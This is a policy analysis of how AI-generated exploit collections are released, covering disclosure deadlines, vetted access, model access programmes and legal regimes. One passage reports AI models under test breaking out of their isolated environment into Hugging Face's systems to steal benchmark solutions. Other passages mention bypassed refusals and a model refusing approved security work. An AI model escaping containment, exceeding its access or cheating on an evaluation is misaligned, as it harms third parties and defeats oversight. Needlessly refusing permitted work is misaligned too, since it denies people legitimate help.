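Attackers can still use an exploit for a patched flaw against any system whose owner hasn't installed the patch. The CVE-GENIE team is therefore wrong to say that including only patched flaws prevents attackers from using its exploits against real systems.

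EternalBlue is the best-known counterexample. Microsoft patched the Windows flaw it uses in March 2017. In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, which was widely attributed to the US National Security Agency. In May, the WannaCry worm used it to infect more than 200,000 computers, even though the patch had been out for about two months. The agency had reportedly kept the exploit secret for years. Keeping a collection secret also carries risks, because vendors can't fix flaws they don't know about and the secrecy stops protecting people once someone steals the collection.

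How much protection a patch gives depends on how long people have had to install it. With a patching half-life of $H$ days, the share of systems still open after $T$ days is:

$$\text{share still vulnerable} = 2^{-T/H}$$

| Patching half-life | Published with the patch | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 100% | 0.1% | Almost none |
| 30 days | 100% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 150 days | 100% | 87% | 66% |

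By this measure, the three-month minimum in *CyberGym* is a real safeguard for software that people patch at an ordinary pace, but a weak one for equipment they rarely update. The rules for CVE-GENIE and *ExploitGym* only require that a patch exist, so they set no minimum wait. Most of CVE-GENIE's flaws were probably several months old when the team released its exploits, so the release was safer than the rule required.

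Some patches are also incomplete. *CyberGym* tested AI agents and found 18 flaws that the original patch hadn't fully fixed, one of which still affected the latest version of the program. These are about 1.2% of the benchmark's 1,507 flaws, but the true share may be higher, because *CyberGym* detected a bad patch only when an agent's input happened to crash the patched program.

There is a better argument for releasing exploits for patched flaws. Google Project Zero (2019), Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, considers that publishing a source-code patch usually amounts to disclosing the flaw, even if nobody labels it as a security fix. Attackers study patches, so keeping the details secret afterwards mostly affects defenders, who have less time to do the same analysis. That is a good reason to publish a description of the flaw soon after the patch, but a weaker reason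 to publish a finished exploit, since many AI agents can't write one even with the patch.

### Publishing the targets but not the exploits

Mai and colleagues published all 510 of their test servers with instructions for using them, so other researchers can test their own agents on the same servers. Attackers gain much less from this release, as with other packaged targets.

The main drawback of withholding code is that it makes results harder to check. For example, one total in the TermiAgent study doesn't match its published breakdown, and nobody outside the team can rerun TermiAgent to find out which is right because the agent isn't public.

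CVE-Bench has a similar restriction for a different reason. Steel.dev, which keeps a registry of AI benchmarks, says the reference exploits are private to prevent contamination, where a model could score well because it saw the answers in training. The project's GitHub page, uiuc-kang-lab's *CVE-Bench*, records the release of one example exploit in July 2025. Kang, whose laboratory built the benchmark, says the US and British AI safety institutes, OpenAI and Anthropic also have the benchmark.

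Keeping the exploits private probably no longer protects much. In the original tests, agents exploited at most 25% of the flaws when given a description. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists a score of 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Later audits found problems with how that version of the benchmark judged success, so the true figure may be lower. Even so, a strong model can write many of the withheld exploits.

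For the Linux kernel, *ExploitGym* took full exploits from a public Google programme and cut them down to inputs that only trigger the flaw. This makes the benchmark a fair test, but attackers can still get the full exploits from the same programme.

Withholding solutions can also make them a target for theft by AI models, as happened in July 2026. OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, with their safeguards turned off. According to Fortune (2026), the models correctly guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, held the solutions. Willison describes how they broke out of OpenAI's isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test. Anyone who stores exploits privately now has to protect them from the AI agents being tested with them.

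### Giving exploits to people who have been checked

Mai and colleagues plan to share TermiAgent and a limited set of exploits with researchers who apply, prove their qualifications and sign a responsible-use agreement. They describe this as a future step, so there is no record yet of how many people apply, who gets turned down or whether anything leaks.

Such vetting favours people backed by an institution. A university researcher can easily prove who they are and why they want the code. It is harder for a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project, a self-taught researcher or the only security employee at a small company, although all have a legitimate use for exploits.

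An attacker might not need a leaked copy of the library, because the TermiAgent paper explains how its packaging software works and the original exploits are still on GitHub. Withholding the finished library protects against attackers who can't repeat the engineering and delays the rest.

Vetted access can leak through any recipient. If each of $n$ recipients independently has a probability $q$ of leaking the collection, the chance of at least one leak is:

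$$P(\text{leak}) = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

If each recipient had a 1% chance of leaking the collection (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 18% with 20 recipients and 63% with 100. Better vetting lowers the risk per recipient, $q$, but each new recipient adds risk. A team that wants to help many defenders therefore has to accept a higher chance of a leak than one that wants to help a few.

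Microsoft's experience shows this risk is real. Its Active Protections Program gives selected security companies early details of flaws so they can prepare defences. In 2012, attack code for a flaw in Windows' remote-access feature leaked, and Microsoft expelled a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement. In 2025, after attacks on its SharePoint software raised suspicions of another leak, Microsoft stopped giving proof-of-concept code to partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. All partners in those countries, including honest ones, now get only a written description when the patch comes out.

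By default, Google Project Zero refuses to share its reports with other organisations affected by a flaw. It says that when people have shared reports under embargo, leaks became more likely, patches took longer and the criteria for including people were inconsistent. It gives no numbers, but it has handled more than 2,000 vulnerability reports, so its experience deserves some weight.

### Waiting before publishing

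Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives a vendor 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor meets the deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so a flaw patched on day 47 becomes public on day 77. If the vendor misses it, the team publishes on day 90. A vendor can ask for up to 14 extra days. When attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90, but users still get 30 days to install a patch that arrives on time.

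Google Project Zero enforces these deadlines strictly. By its own count, it has made exceptions in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest was 216 days, for the processor flaws known as Spectre and Meltdown.

There is reasonable evidence that the deadlines speed up fixes. Before the team existed, its researchers let vendors choose the date for more than a decade, and many fixes took over six months. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of the flaws the team reported before the deadline. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years. Vendors generally got better at handling security reports in that period, so the deadlines may not explain all of the improvement.

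The evidence that the 30-day wait protects users is much weaker. The team says attackers reuse its reports at about the same rate whether or not a patch exists when the reports come out, but it doesn't publish the figures.

Those details can include proof-of-concept code. The team argues that this code usually covers only one part of an attack, and that anyone able to build the rest could have attacked with some other flaw. This argument was strong when building the rest took an expert, but it is weaker now that AI agents can do some of that work.

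In July 2025 the team also began a trial of early announcements. It now publishes the vendor's name, the affected product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. Willis (2025) explains that a company often has a fix long before the companies that build on its software pass it on to users. Those companies learn from an early announcement to expect a fix. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about the change.

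Willis said the announcements wouldn't help attackers because they contain no technical details or proof-of-concept code. That was probably right in 2025, but it is less certain now. An AI agent has since turned a rough hint into a working exploit for a simple flaw in a small library, and a list of recent reports shows which components have several unfixed flaws. The added risk may still be low, because big companies' products are much harder targets than that library.

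The trial was still running on 3 November 2026, when Google Project Zero last updated its *Reporting Transparency* page. The page listed 57 fixed flaws from that year's reports, with a median fixing time of 42 days. The true median is probably higher, because this figure excludes flaws that vendors are still working on. Three of the fixes took more than 90 days. Another six flaws were past the deadline and still unfixed, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

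The page has a column for the date when the first known user's device got the fix, but the entry is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 flaws. The trial is meant to get fixes to users sooner, so without those dates it will be hard to tell whether the trial is working.

### Publishing detection rules instead

A researcher can also keep the exploit private and publish a rule that detects the attack. The React team did something similar for React2Shell, withholding the technical details while hosting companies set up temporary protections. Those companies' customers got some protection before they installed anything themselves.

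Under this option, people who want to check the protection can't, because they have no exploit to test it with. People who run their own servers without a commercial security product may get no benefit from the rule.

Detection rules and tools can also reveal the attack they are meant to stop. A rule has to specify what a malicious request looks like, and a test for a flaw may have to trigger that flaw. Attackers needed only a minor change to turn one public cPanel detection tool into an exploit. A rule that detects the attack's effects, such as a web server unexpectedly starting another program, would be safer to publish, but it would catch the attack later and might raise more false alarms.

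Attack records can't easily show how well this works. A company's logs may record a blocked attack, but not whether the attacker would have succeeded without the rule, or whether publishing the exploit too would have led to a better rule.

### Restricting the model instead of the code

AI companies have begun limiting access to the models most capable of attacks. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing. Cheng and colleagues explain that the model's ability to develop exploits was one of the main reasons. Anthropic also has a Cyber Verification Program, which places fewer restrictions on approved defenders so that the company can block everyone else more aggressively. OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber.

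Unlike withholding code, these programmes address the risk that a model writes an exploit nobody has published. They also let companies keep publishing research tools. Cheng and colleagues released the data and software for SCONE-bench while Mythos Preview stayed restricted. In SCONE-bench, models try to steal money from smart contracts, which are programs that control funds on a blockchain.

The most direct evidence comes from *ExploitGym*, where OpenAI's standard filters stopped every attempt by GPT-5.5. Some attempts got as far as using tools, but none went beyond exploring the target. The test used only ordinary prompts, though, and Lotfi and colleagues reported in 2025 that they could get around the refusals of the public models they used.

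A model can still refuse requests from approved defenders, because the programmes turn off the filters but not any refusals the model learned in training. GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the benchmark's tasks for safety reasons, even though the researchers had approved access.

People outside the programmes have complained about unequal access. Willison called the Hugging Face break-in the strongest case yet that this imbalance is making software harder to secure. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, drew a similar lesson and called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

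The incident supports their concern that the organisations under attack may have weaker models than the attacker. It is less clear that broader access would have prevented the incident. The models that broke in were in an authorised test with their safeguards off. Giving more organisations models without safeguards would create more places where the same thing could happen. A company could instead offer defenders stronger models with the filters partly on, though the filters might block some of the defenders' legitimate work.

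Restrictions on a model can also lose their value when someone else releases an equally capable one, which Cheng and colleagues expected to happen by May 2027. The restrictions also don't affect the small open models that can already use ready-made exploits. Project Glasswing is therefore best understood as a head start for defenders, and its value depends on how many flaws they fix before it ends.

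### GitHub and Metasploit

GitHub's rules matter more than any single research team's because so much exploit code first appears there. In March 2021, the Vietnamese researcher Nguyen Jang posted a proof of concept for flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email server, about a week after Microsoft patched them. Attackers were already breaking into thousands of servers. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed the code within hours, saying its rules didn't allow proof-of-concept code for a recent flaw under active attack. Many researchers objected, and some accused GitHub of protecting its owner's product.

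GitHub asked for public comments on new wording and adopted it that June. The policy explicitly allows exploits and other security research that people could use for good or harm, and GitHub assumes that people who post this material mean well. The policy forbids using GitHub to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, for example by delivering malware or controlling infected machines.

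Under its policy, GitHub can restrict an exploit in rare cases of very widespread abuse, when attackers are fetching the code from its site during a campaign. It would normally require people to log in to get the code, and remove it only as a last resort. Restrictions should be temporary where possible, and authors can appeal.

Under this wording, an active attack alone no longer justifies removing a proof of concept. GitHub would also need to show that the attackers were using its site to carry out the attack. The rule protects GitHub from being used in an attack, but it does little to stop an attacker from downloading an exploit and running it elsewhere. A login requirement might stop simple automated downloads, but anyone can open an account, and nobody can recall existing copies.

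Metasploit is just as open. Its maintainers review each contribution and ask authors to state whether an exploit might crash the target or leave traces, which makes authorised testing safer. They don't check who downloads Metasploit, and they don't wait for most people to patch before adding an exploit. For example, Metasploit had a working exploit for React2Shell two days after the fix.

Rapid7, which develops Metasploit, normally gives vendors about 60 days before publishing a flaw its own researchers found. But if a vendor releases a fix without publicly saying what it fixes, Rapid7 aims to publish the details within 24 hours. In March 2024 JetBrains fixed two flaws in its TeamCity software without agreeing on a date with Rapid7, which published full details the same day. JetBrains said attackers began compromising customers' servers within hours, and it blamed the early publication.

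Rapid7 reasons that skilled attackers will find a quiet fix anyway, while customers won't know that they need to install it quickly. The TeamCity attacks show that this policy did harm, but not whether it did more harm than the alternative would have, because nobody knows how soon attackers would have worked out the flaws from the fix.

### China's rules

China regulates publication much more directly. Its Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities took effect on 1 September 2021. They require a company to report a flaw in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. They also restrict what researchers can publish:

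- Researchers may not publish a flaw before the vendor has a fix, unless they have assessed the need with the vendor and reported to the authorities.
- They may not publish or supply tools made specifically for exploiting flaws to endanger network security.
- They may not give undisclosed details to foreign organisations or individuals, except the maker of the product.
- During major national events, they need permission from the Ministry of Public Security to publish.

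The rule on tools could cover an exploit collection, but its wording leaves it unclear whether a proof of concept for testing counts. Mai and colleagues work at Fudan University in Shanghai, so the rules presumably apply to them, but their stated reason for withholding TermiAgent is the risk of misuse.

Under the rules, foreign defenders get no early warning of a flaw unless they made the affected product. The government also learns about flaws while most are still unfixed, which creates another place they can leak from. In 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found the Log4Shell flaw, and the company reported it to the software's maintainers first. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't told it promptly.

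Microsoft argued in its 2022 *Digital Defense Report* that the rules had probably contributed to greater use of zero-days by Chinese state groups. The timing is consistent with this, but those groups were also growing more skilled and buying flaws elsewhere. No public evidence shows whether the ban on early publication has reduced attacks inside China.

### Export controls

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 countries, including the United States and most of Europe but not China, to control exports of weapons and of technology with military uses. In 2013 its members extended the controls to tools for creating, delivering or controlling "intrusion software", and to technology for developing it. Intrusion software includes software that gets past a computer's defences to steal data or run outside commands. The members mainly wanted to stop companies from selling surveillance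 tools to repressive governments, but researchers feared they would need an export licence to report a flaw to a foreign vendor.

The members responded in 2017 by exempting technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or deal with an attack. The disclosure exemption covers reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, and analysing it with them. Each country puts the controls into its own law, so the details differ.

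A separate exception covers software and technology in the public domain, meaning that people can get it without restrictions on passing it on. A team that posts its whole exploit collection online is therefore generally outside the controls, but a team that shares its tools only with vetted foreign researchers, who promise not to pass them on, can't rely on this exception. The second team may not qualify for the disclosure exemption either, if the recipients want to study AI agents rather than fix a particular flaw.

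Such a team might still not need a licence, depending on its country and what its tools do. But legal advice costs money, and the uncertainty could push a small team towards full release or complete secrecy. The controls shut out buyers and researchers in countries for which a licence is hard to get. They can't stop people from copying public code across borders, so they affect commercial attack tools more than the exploits this debate is mostly about.

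### The EU's reporting duties

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act regulates the makers of products with digital elements, from phones to business software. Its reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The reports go to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

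The duty starts with reliable evidence of a malicious attack, so neither publishing a proof of concept nor a researcher's own testing triggers it. The Act doesn't tell researchers when they may release exploits, but it affects them indirectly, because a manufacturer has a day to warn the authorities if attackers start using a newly published exploit.

While the EU was drafting the Act, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that it would tell many government bodies about unfixed flaws, and that spies could misuse this information or thieves could steal it. The final text lets the team that receives a report delay passing it on for good security reasons. The 72-hour notification also has to include only general information about the flaw and the exploit, so a stolen report should be less useful than a stolen exploit. An AI agent that can work from a rough description makes that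 difference smaller.

From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will also have to publish information about the flaws they have fixed once an update is available. In justified cases, they may delay this until users have had a chance to install the update. This allows a waiting period like Project Zero's, but the manufacturer decides when to use it, and the Act does not stop outside researchers from publishing first.
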